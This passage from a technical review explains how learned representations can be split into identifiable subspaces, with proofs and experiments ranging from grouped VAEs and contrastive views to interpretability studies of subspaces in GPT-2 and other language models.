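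Researchers chose their subspaces for different reasons. Shukla and colleagues used three vectors for the digits because they saw the digit itself, stroke width and stroke slant as the three main attributes. They made the vectors the same size to simplify the mathematics. Awiszus and colleagues chose one subspace for each region of the face. Stühmer and colleagues found that providing plenty of subspaces was enough, since the model usually left unnecessary dimensions unused.

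Unused dimensions solve only part of the problem. If a group is too small for its factor, part of the factor is encoded in another group or lost. If a group is too large, the spare axes may stay empty, or they may encode a second, independent factor, which the penalty does not discourage. Merging two groups never increases the between-subspace total correlation, so choosing the grouping with the lowest penalty does not reliably find the right one.

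Reconstruction error doesn't determine how many groups to use either. When Li and colleagues divided the 12 axes of their cortex model into between one and 12 groups, reconstruction quality hardly changed. They list having to specify the groups in advance as a limitation, and suggest using domain knowledge or model selection criteria. They also warn that, although DisRNN can handle groups that are larger than necessary, very large groups make training less efficient and the model worse.

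### What a group means

Even a correct grouping can put several meanings in one subspace. For example, beards and sex are strongly dependent in photographs of faces, which Li and colleagues also used to test PDisVAE. A model trained to make its subspaces independent therefore tends to encode both in the same subspace, but a person who wants to add a beard without changing anything else would consider the result entangled.

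Li and colleagues reply that statistical and semantic units need not coincide. PDisVAE is meant to find groups that are independent in the data, whether people have one word or several for a group's contents. This is a sound defence of the method's definition, but it also means that low total correlation between subspaces is not evidence that each group represents one recognisable factor. Checking that requires other means, such as labels or edited images.

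Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later renamed DisRNN to FacRNN in *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics*, replacing "disentangled" in the title with "factorized". The new name describes the distribution the penalty encourages, one that factorises over groups, without implying anything about what the groups mean.

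## What can be recovered when only whole subspaces are constrained

Independence determines the irreducible subspaces of a linear mixture, but not the latent subspaces of a flexible nonlinear decoder. To rule out codes that mix the factors, researchers use related images, interventions or assumptions about how the factors affect the image. Their proofs then usually show that a method recovers whole subspaces, not single axes.

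### Block identifiability

Let u be the true values of one group of factors, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a square, and let û be the part of the learned code that should represent them. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call u block-identified if there is an invertible function h with

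û = h(u).

The learned part then holds everything there is to know about u and does not vary with anything else. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, set a definition of this kind beside the stricter one for single axes, which requires

ẑ_π(i) = φᵢ(zᵢ)

for every factor i. Here π reorders the axes and each φᵢ is an invertible function of one variable. The two definitions agree if every subspace has one dimension.

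With a two-dimensional position they differ a lot. Suppose h(x, y) = (x + y², y), so that a square at (1, 2) has the code (5, 2). Lowering the second coordinate to 1 while holding the first at 5 moves the square sideways and down to (4, 1). The code satisfies the definition even though its first coordinate is neither horizontal position nor any other property with a name.

Tasks that use the whole subspace still work. Anything that depends on position can be predicted from û, because a predictor can undo h. The predictor may need to be nonlinear. For example, the boundary between squares left and right of centre is a straight line in the true coordinates but a parabola in the code. Tests of invariance also work, since two images have the same û exactly when their squares are in the same place. However, the distance between two codes is a poor measure of how far a square has moved.

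Swapping position between two codes works only if the rest of each code contains no information about position. Suppose the rest stores brightness plus x. For a square with x = 1 and brightness 2, it stores 3. If the position is then replaced with that of a square at x = 3, the decoder computes the brightness as 3 − 3 = 0 instead of 2. To guarantee that swapping position changes nothing else, a theorem has to identify the remaining subspace as well.

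### Two views that share content

Many vision models learn from pairs of altered copies of an image, made for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. Von Kügelgen and colleagues divide the factors behind such a pair into content c, which both copies share, and style s, which may change:

x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃).

The results assume that f is smooth and invertible, that the factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere, and that the number of content dimensions is known. Each style coordinate must also have some chance of changing, and its new value must be able to fall anywhere in some range around the old one. Style may depend on content, and the content coordinates may depend on each other.

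In one version of the theorem, the encoder g outputs codes in a unit cube with as many dimensions as the content, and training minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The left-hand term makes the codes of the two copies agree. The entropy H spreads the codes evenly over the cube, so the encoder can't satisfy the other term by giving every image the same code. Any encoder that reaches the minimum block-identifies the content. The proof has three steps:

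1. Perfect agreement and perfectly even codes are possible together. An encoder could extract c and replace each coordinate by its rank among contents with the same earlier coordinates. Every encoder at the minimum must therefore achieve both.
2. Suppose the code depended on a style coordinate somewhere. Small changes in that coordinate would alter the code, and such changes occur with positive probability, so some pairs would disagree. The code is therefore a function of c alone.
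3. This function maps the content smoothly onto evenly spread codes with the same number of dimensions, which forces it to be invertible.

Step 1 uses the same rank construction that makes independent axes meaningless in nonlinear ICA. The construction is harmless here because it only changes coordinates inside the content subspace.

In simulations, regressions from the learned code predicted content with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. They also predicted style with an R² of up to 0.80 when content and style were dependent. The code need not contain separate information about style for this to happen, since content alone predicts any style that depends on it.

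The result requires the code to have the right number of dimensions. If it has too few, it cannot hold all the content. If it has too many, content alone cannot fill the cube, so the entropy term favours encoding style as well. The choice of alterations also defines what counts as content. If training never changes the colour of the square, colour is content, whether or not that was intended. Since this encoder outputs only content, the theorem doesn't provide the separate style subspace that a swap needs.

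### Factors that change different pixels

*Mechanistic Independence* does without pairs and restricts the decoder instead. Let Dᵢ(a) be the list of pixel changes when factor i moves slightly in direction a. In the strictest version, two factors are independent if

Dᵢ(a) • Dⱼ(b) = 0

for every code and all directions a and b, where • multiplies the lists entry by entry. No pixel then responds to both factors. Perpendicular effects require only that the products add up to zero, as they do when the grey square moves to the right and grows, although both change the same pixels. Under the stricter criterion, position and size must share a subspace, and a second square that never touches the first gets a subspace of its own.

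Each factor must also be irreducible, meaning that its directions never split into two complementary sets with disjoint effects. Without this condition, a model could break factors into parts and recombine the parts arbitrarily. For example, the position of a single soft-edged square is irreducible because every pair of directions has overlapping effects. Horizontal movement changes the left and right edges and vertical movement changes the top and bottom, but both change the corners. The effects of any other pair of directions overlap along at least two edges.

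The theorem says that if the true factors are irreducible and have disjoint effects, and a learned decoder has the same number of subspaces with disjoint effects, then each learned subspace matches one factor, up to order and an invertible change of coordinates inside it. Both decoders must be smooth and locally invertible, and the learned one must be able to produce every true image. The argument compares small changes in the two codes:

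1. Let the matrix A describe how the true factors change the pixels, and let B describe how the learned code changes the true factors. The learned decoder then changes the pixels by C = AB.
2. Suppose factor i depended on two learned subspaces. Since B is invertible, changes in the learned code can move factor i in every direction, and one can choose a complete set of directions that comes partly from one subspace and partly from the other.
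3. The learned subspaces have disjoint effects, so these two groups of directions would change different pixels.
4. Factor i would then be reducible, which contradicts the assumption. (If it has only one dimension, both subspaces move it in the same direction and change the same pixels, which is also a contradiction.)

This proves a match near each code. Extending it to the whole latent space requires further conditions, including that when any one factor is fixed, the possible values of the others form a connected set. The proof does not depend on the distribution of the factors, so the factors can be strongly dependent.

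Disjoint effects are rare in photographs, where one object casts a shadow on another or partly hides it. The paper therefore proves similar theorems for weaker criteria:

| Criterion | Condition | What breaks it in images |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint effects | No pixel responds to two factors | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| Additive effects | The image is a sum of one image per factor | Usually shadows, reflections and partial occlusion |
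| No containment | Neither of two sets of affected pixels contains the other | An object visible only through its reflection |
| Sparsity gap | The Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries only when its axes respect the factors | Possibly, one-dimensional factors that share over half their pixels |

The containment criterion holds only for a fixed set of axes, and its theorem requires the learned decoder's Jacobian to have no more nonzero entries than the true decoder's. The sparsity gap cannot be optimised directly. A substitute penalty on pixels that respond to several subspaces worked when the overlap was small, but with more overlap, training was more likely to get stuck in a bad solution.

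Even if the decoder preserves small distances and the factors have perpendicular effects, they can be recovered only up to a linear transformation and a shift, unless one adds assumptions about their distribution.

### Correlations across several views

Canonical correlation analysis takes two views of the same scene and finds features of each that correlate as strongly as possible. It requires the features within a view to be uncorrelated and to have variance 1, so a model cannot simply repeat the best one. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, ask what a neural network with this objective recovers when view i is

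xᵢ = gᵢ(Aᵢc + εᵢ).

The vector c is common to all views, εᵢ is specific to view i, Aᵢ is a matrix, and gᵢ is an unknown smooth, invertible function. The entries of c and εᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. The aim is to recover the directions in which the views are correlated.

Under the Gaussian assumption, linear features can be compared with nonlinear ones. For two views, a linear change of coordinates gives matched pairs (u₁, v₁), (u₂, v₂), …, which are independent of each other and have correlations t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ …. The squares u₁² and v₁² then have correlation t₁². If the first two correlations are 0.9 and 0.7, the squares have correlation 0.81, which is higher than 0.7, so a two-dimensional code would store u₁ and u₁² and omit u₂. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, it would store u₁ and u₂, because 0.85 is higher than 0.81.

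Han and colleagues prove that if the weakest correlation exceeds the square of the strongest, a large enough code contains the whole correlated subspace, up to a rotation or reflection of rescaled coordinates. With three or more views, intersecting the subspaces from the separate pairs keeps only what all views share. For a fixed encoder, the error from using a sample of size n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but this bound does not cover errors from training the encoder.

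The researchers tested the method with three views and measured the angles between the recovered and true subspaces, where zero means exact recovery. On simulated data, the average angle was about 5 degrees and the largest about 8. On rendered images of objects with 11 known factors, which fit the model only approximately, the average was about 8 degrees and the largest about 10.5. InfoNCE, a standard contrastive method, did almost as well. Barlow Twins, which also discourages correlated features, had largest angles above 80 degrees. When the researchers violated the condition on the correlations, some recovered directions stayed far from the true ones.

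In the simulations, every direction seems to have some correlation between the views. If so, the simulations show that the method can avoid nonlinear features but provide little evidence that it removes private variation.

### Prediction without reconstruction

A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting one observation's code from another's, without a decoder. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to separate an invariant subspace, z_H, from a variant one, z_L. For a robot that pushes a cube, the task could be invariant and the camera angle variant.

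Their proof builds on an earlier result for LeJEPA, a model of the same kind. Suppose the factors are independent standard Gaussians and a later state is

z⁽²⁾ = ρz⁽¹⁾ + √(1 − ρ²)ε,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and ε is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The best prediction code, normalised to uncorrelated axes with variance 1, is then r = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. Nothing nonlinear remains unknown, but Q can still mix the subspaces:

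r_H = A₁₁z_H + A₁₂z_L and r_L = A₂₁z_H + A₂₂z_L.

SplitJEPA also trains on matched pairs that share z_H but differ in z_L, and requires r_H to be the same within each pair. The difference between the two values of r_H is A₁₂Δz_L, where Δz_L is the change in the variant part. If the changes across all pairs cover every direction of z_L, r_H can match exactly in every pair only if A₁₂ is zero. The rows of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular, so A₁₁ is then orthogonal. Its columns therefore already have length 1, and since the full columns of Q also have length 1, A₂₁ must be zero. The theorem thus identifies both subspaces, up to a rotation or reflection inside each.

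Recovery requires changes that cover every direction of the varying subspace. If the camera and the lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some other combination of the two never changes, and the model cannot separate it from invariant content. The researcher also has to know the size of both subspaces.

In a simulation that satisfied the Gaussian assumption, every method used the same trained encoder, whose whole code recovered the factors with an R² of about 0.998. SplitJEPA's invariant subspace recovered the invariant factors equally well when the pairs were correctly matched, but its R² fell to 0.713 when they were shuffled. LeJEPA's invariant subspace reached 0.961. Because the whole code contained the factors in every case, these differences reflect how well the invariant factors were separated from the rest.

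Hua and colleagues then trained simulated robot arms to imitate 800 successful attempts at each of two tasks. The table shows how often the arm succeeded to within 10 cm (%):

| Input to the robot's policy | Push, familiar conditions | Push, new camera | Push, combined visual changes | Pick up, familiar conditions | Pick up, new camera | Pick up, combined visual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
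| Raw input | 98.0 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| R3M, an existing visual encoder | 97.7 | 48.0 | 25.8 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 10.0 |
| LeJEPA | 67.3 | 25.0 | 28.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| SplitJEPA, invariant subspace | 99.3 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| SplitJEPA, both subspaces | 99.3 | 75.3 | 70.2 | 46.3 | 27.7 | 30.3 |

SplitJEPA was clearly more robust, but policies that received both subspaces did about as well as those that received only the invariant one, so the improvement did not come from discarding the variant subspace. The matched pairs, which included views of the same scene from two cameras, probably improved the representation as a whole. In theory, a change confined to z_L should not affect a policy that uses only r_H, yet a new camera lowered that policy's success at pushing from 99.3% to 71.5%. The robot data match the assumptions only roughly, since different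 attempts at a task are never exact counterparts.

### Interventions on groups of variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover variables that influence one another, so it cannot assume that they are independent. It often relies on interventions, which change how some variables are generated. In the general nonlinear setting, earlier theorems for recovering single variables required two sufficiently different interventions on every variable, each changing only that variable and cutting its dependence on its causes. Acartürk and colleagues drop these requirements and aim to recover only the active block, the set of all variables that at least one intervention changes. They do not need to know which intervention changed which variables.

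The method compares the gradient of the log density, called the score, with and without an intervention. The difference between the two scores is zero for every variable except those the intervention targets and their direct causes. Suppose an intervention alters how height depends on foot length. The change in density then depends on both, so foot length appears in the score difference even if the intervention left it alone. This explains the first of two conditions:

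- Every direct cause of a variable in the active block is also in the block.
- At almost every point, the score differences from all the interventions together span the block. This takes at least as many interventions as the block has variables.

Acartürk and colleagues also assume independent samples, a known total number of variables and perfect reconstruction. Under these assumptions, if the learned score differences are confined to as many axes as the block has variables, those axes encode the block's variables up to an invertible change of coordinates. The remaining axes can still mix variables from outside the block with those inside it.

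They tested the approach on pictures of a simulated six-joint robot arm, taken from two cameras. The first experiment met the older, stricter assumptions and tried to recover each joint separately. The squared error averaged 0.105 square radians across the joints. RoboPEPP, a supervised method, had an error of 0.153 with 1% of the training labels and 0.081 with 5% (about 6,500 poses). Their method used no labels in training, though they used 1,000 separate samples to put each recovered axis on the right scale.

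The second experiment used videos, which violate even the new conditions. Successive frames are dependent, joints other than the target also move, and the codes have more axes than the arm has joints. For a code with 32 axes, the penalty on score differences outside the chosen block raised the R² for predicting the joints from that block from 0.23 to 0.61. The R² from the whole code fell from 0.77 to 0.67, so the penalty concentrated information in the block but lost some overall. However, the interventions seem to have targeted all six joints between them. If so, there were no other joints to separate them from, and the experiment tests whether the penalty concentrates information more than whether it recovers one group among several.

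### How much the data must supply

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study what can be recovered without extra views or interventions, using the pattern of which factors affect which measurements. Suppose the left half of a picture depends on one object and the lighting, while the right half depends on another object and the same lighting. Their theory separates the subspace that affects only the left half, the one that affects only the right half and the one that affects both. The factors need not be independent, but the decoder must be smooth and invertible. Training favours a Jacobian with few nonzero entries.

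If every measurement depends on every factor, there is only one subspace and nothing to separate. This limits the method for ordinary images, because Zheng and colleagues count a factor as affecting a pixel if it does for at least one code. An object that can move anywhere in the picture therefore affects every pixel. The criterion of disjoint effects avoids this by considering each code separately.

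| Result | Needed besides single images | Subspaces may be dependent | Unknown inside a subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Pairs with the same content | Yes | Any invertible map |
| *Mechanistic Independence*, disjoint effects | Nothing, but a restricted decoder | Yes | Any invertible map |
| Han and colleagues | Matched views | No | Rotation or reflection |
| Hua and colleagues | Successive states and matched pairs | No | Rotation or reflection |
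| Acartürk and colleagues | Interventions | Yes | Any invertible map |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nothing, but a sparse decoder | Yes | Any invertible map |

The more precise recovery results rely on Gaussian assumptions, which also make the subspaces independent. Results that allow dependent subspaces leave more undetermined within each subspace, and they still require related data or a restricted decoder.

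If someone later wants named axes, a linear regression on a few labelled images can find the original coordinates when only a rotation or reflection is unknown. The regression has to learn a nonlinear function if any invertible map is possible, and that usually takes many more labels.

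## Separate subspaces in the activations of trained language models

Ordinary language models are trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), with no constraint on their subspaces. Researchers examine the trained network's activations, which are the vectors it computes, to see whether separate subspaces have formed anyway. Most of this work is on the residual stream of transformers, the standard architecture for language models. The residual stream is a vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output.

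### More features than dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as "the previous token is *the*". The residual stream of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 768 perpendicular directions. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

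Overlapping features can sometimes be read without error. Suppose three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the network reads each one by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only one feature is active, the other two dot products are negative, so the network reads all three correctly. If two features are active with strength 1, each reads as ½. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out and each reads as 0. Features that never occur together can therefore share dimensions with little error, but features that often occur together are better kept perpendicular.

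Huang and Hahn (2025) extend this idea to groups of features in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. The previous token cannot be both "the" and "a", so those two features exclude each other and can overlap. Either token can occur at almost any position in the text, so features for position should lie in a perpendicular subspace. Features within a group are strongly dependent because only one can be active at a time, but the groups can be independent of each other.

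To test this, they trained a small network to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 numbers and then reconstruct them. In each example, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, features from different groups were always perpendicular, while those in the same group overlapped. The reconstruction missed only 5.9% of the variance. Separation depended on how often the groups were active together. When each group was active only 25% of the time, the groups were no longer fully perpendicular.

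### Features that need more than one direction

A single feature may also need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
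- **Mixture:** b is zero for some of the inputs, and the remaining inputs take values that do not overlap with these.

Latitude and longitude might be separable. A code that gives each breed of dog its own direction is a mixture. Separability is close to Theis's condition for splitting a subspace, but the mixture condition is new. Huang and Hahn compare their groups to irreducible features, but a group of mutually exclusive features is a mixture, because whenever one feature is active, the activation lies on that feature's line. Such a group would therefore be reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, even though its features are dependent.

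Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around zero along some direction. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The team looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which express activations as sums of a few directions (or, in some newer versions, subspaces) from a large learned dictionary. They clustered similar dictionary directions, then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time. Of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the cluster for days of the week ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, the one for years of the 20th century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th. In each of these clusters,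 the days, years or months lay in order around a circle.

A model may have a circle in its activations without using it. The team asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". GPT-2 has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, so the team used these two models to test whether the circles affect the answers.

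They found the plane that contained the circle, moved Monday's point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word, so the circle was nearly sufficient for the calculation. When they moved the point to other positions in Mistral's plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the model uses both coordinates together.

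The circle also has values between the seven days. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. If the circle consisted of only seven isolated points, a line through any two of them would contain two sevenths of the data, and the feature would be a mixture under the definition. Engels and colleagues found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and did not know whether this was because of their method or because such features are rare.

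### Neighbour distance minimisation

Huang and Hahn divide the entire activation space at once. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, learns an orthogonal matrix R, rotates every activation h to Rh, and cuts the resulting coordinates into subspaces. Within each subspace, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖u_s(n) − u_s(n*)‖,

where u_s(n) is the part of activation n in subspace s, n* is its nearest neighbour there, and N is the number of activations. R cannot reduce the distances just by shrinking the data, because rotations preserve length.

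Suppose a three-dimensional space has a group of three features in the horizontal plane and a group of two on the vertical axis. Activations projected onto the horizontal plane fall on only three lines, so each activation has close neighbours. A subspace that combines one horizontal axis with the vertical axis mixes the two groups, so the projected activations spread over a whole plane and their neighbours are further away.

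The method also has to find the subspaces' sizes. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and trains R. It then estimates the mutual information between each pair of subspaces, divides it by their combined number of dimensions, and merges pairs that exceed a threshold. Training and merging alternate until no pair exceeds the threshold. For the network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, the method found two subspaces of six dimensions each, and each matched one group of features almost exactly. On larger artificial examples, with up to 400 features, it came close to the right division but sometimes got stuck on a worse one.

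Huang and Hahn also describe their objective as reducing the total correlation between subspaces. As with rotations in ICA, this means reducing the sum of the subspaces' entropies. Nearest-neighbour distances give an estimate of entropy, because points from a lower-entropy distribution lie closer together.

The link is only heuristic because the entropy estimate uses the logarithms of the distances, multiplied by the number of dimensions, while the training objective adds up the distances themselves. For example, suppose all distances within a subspace are equal, and one way of dividing a space into two subspaces of equal size gives distances of 1 and 4, while another gives 2.4 and 2.4. The training objective favors the second division, whose distances have the lower sum (4.8 compared with 5), but the first has the lower summed logarithms (1.39 compared with 1.75) and therefore the lower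 estimated entropy. Huang and Hahn tried including the logarithm, but it did not help.

The estimated mutual information between pairs of subspaces fell substantially during training. But low values for every pair do not guarantee low total correlation, as the three-bit example showed. The merging step has the same limitation.

### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces on two tasks for which earlier studies had worked out how GPT-2 Small finds the answer. In one, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. In the other, it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later.

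The five tests each concern one piece of information:

1. The previous token, after layer 4
2. The position of the repeated name, after layer 6
3. The position of the repeated name, after layer 8
4. The repeated name itself, after layer 8
5. The last two digits of the starting year, after layer 9

Each test used activation patching, which runs the model on one sentence but replaces part of its activation with the value from another. Huang and Hahn patched one subspace at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. If a single subspace holds the information, it should account for most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if one has nearly all the effect.

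A large subspace can have a large effect simply because of its size, so they also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance. The table gives the unadjusted coefficients, followed by the average of all 15 scores.

| Subspaces | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
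| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| PCA, largest variances in the smallest subspaces | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| PCA, smallest variances in the smallest subspaces | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

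Neighbour distance minimisation had the best average, and the best score per dimension in every test, though the clusters had better unadjusted scores in tests 3 and 4. Huang and Hahn chose their settings using these same tests, and the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the 24 combinations they tried, so the best average is probably somewhat inflated. They chose the best settings for the clusters in the same way, which makes the comparison with the clusters fairer.

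In test 5, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by about 30 percentage points, while none of the other 12 subspaces lowered it by more than 5.4. Some subspaces also had recognisable meanings. After layer 4, for example, separate subspaces encoded the previous token, the position in the text and the general topic. Several others encoded slightly different versions of the most recent words, and two had no clear meaning.

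The team then tested two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each model a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and asked which prize Planck had won. The model could repeat "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from training. To disrupt recall, the team took activations from a version of the prompt with an invented name in both the statement and the question. To disrupt copying, they took activations from a version with an invented name only in the statement.

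Qwen normally gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace to disrupt recall raised this to 100%, but patching the same subspace to disrupt copying had no effect. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had subspaces that mainly affected one process, whereas with the comparison methods, the two effects were usually correlated. This is good evidence that the divisions are meaningful, although the subspaces could hold supporting information, such as whether a name has appeared before, rather than the facts themselves.

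The method's smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and at least 64 in the larger models, so it could not isolate a two-dimensional circle of weekdays. It also requires the subspaces to be exactly perpendicular, so together they cannot have more dimensions than the activation. Engels and colleagues instead suppose that models store many more low-dimensional features than they have dimensions, in subspaces that are only nearly perpendicular.

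### Predicting the subspaces in advance

With natural text, nobody knows which subspaces a model should form. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Transformers learn factored representations* by training transformers on artificial sequences whose hidden structure they had designed. To predict such a sequence well, a model has to track the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

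Suppose two hidden switches influence the tokens, and that the tokens so far imply an 80% chance that switch A is on and a 30% chance that switch B is on. If these beliefs are independent, the four joint probabilities are:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 24% | 56% |
| A off | 6% | 14% |

A joint code that stores these four probabilities varies in three dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to 1. A factored code stores only the 80% and the 30%, in two perpendicular dimensions, and loses no information because all four probabilities can be calculated from those two numbers. In general, if the parts have d₁, …, d_N hidden dimensions, the joint code needs d₁ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions and the factored code (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

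The factored code loses information when the beliefs are dependent. If the two switches always match and are equally likely to be on or off, each has a 50% chance of being on, just as it does when all four combinations are equally likely. The factored code is identical in these two cases, so it loses the one bit of total correlation that distinguishes them.

Shai and colleagues used five parts with three hidden dimensions each, so the joint code would need 242 dimensions and the factored code 10. Every token combined one symbol from each part, but the model received only a number between 0 and 431 and had to learn the parts from the data. In a trained transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream, 11 dimensions were enough to explain 95% of the variance, compared with predictions of 10 for the factored code and 135 for the joint code. Results were similar with a 480-dimensional residual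 stream, which had ample room for a joint code.

The team found each part's subspace by varying that part's symbols while holding the others fixed. The five parts needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately, but only 12 when counted together. These totals would be equal if the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, so the subspaces overlapped slightly.

The next experiment made each part depend on symbols from earlier parts in a chain. The model still needed only about 10 dimensions. The factored code requires only that the parts' hidden states be conditionally independent, meaning that once the tokens so far are known, knowing one part's state adds no information about the others. The states can still be correlated across sequences, so perpendicular subspaces can hold statistically dependent codes. A penalty on total correlation between subspaces would discourage such codes.

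Finally, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens at random. The input doesn't show which tokens were replaced, and this shared uncertainty makes a model's beliefs about the parts dependent. At every noise level, the models first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions. The activations stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded into more dimensions, which improved the models' predictions.

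The team interprets this as a built-in preference for factored codes. Another possible explanation is that tracking each part separately gives the largest early improvement in prediction, so models learn to do this first. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, also tended towards factored codes, though the separation became less clean as the networks grew. All of these experiments used small models and artificial data, so they show that next-token prediction can produce separate subspaces, but not how often it does so with natural text.

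### Perpendicular under which inner product

These studies measure angles with the ordinary dot product, but a network's outputs do not determine which inner product to use, as Cain's work on hidden layers showed. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a language model's final step, which takes the dot product of a context vector with a vector for each possible next token. After any invertible linear change to the token vectors, a matching change to the context vectors keeps the predictions the same, although the angles between token vectors can change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the claim that models represent concepts linearly as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations are considered equivalent.

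Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose a causal inner product, defined so that two concepts are perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning that either can change without the other, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. Because this perpendicularity is built into the definition, it needs independent evidence before it counts as a discovery about the model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which critiques this paper and a follow-up, reports that the expected perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

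The ordinary dot product may still be informative. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular under this product. Layer normalisation in a transformer also rescales activations by their ordinary length, which limits how freely one can change the coordinates. The dimension count from Shai and colleagues is more robust than the angles, because no invertible linear change of coordinates can turn a code that varies in 10 dimensions into one that varies in 242.

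### When patching a subspace misleads

Patching can also give the wrong impression of what a model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It computes the hidden values

h = (x, 0, x)

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries the number to the output.

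Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by using the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which is normally inactive, so the diagonal only seems to carry the number.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They trained a single direction so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. They did this once in the residual stream and once inside an MLP, a small network within each layer. They then removed the direction's nullspace component, the part that the next matrix maps to zero.

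| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that has no effect on its own was removed, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend patching the residual stream and looking for further evidence about the mechanism. They expect misleading directions to be common in MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP activation has 3,072 dimensions but the MLP's output has 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on the output.

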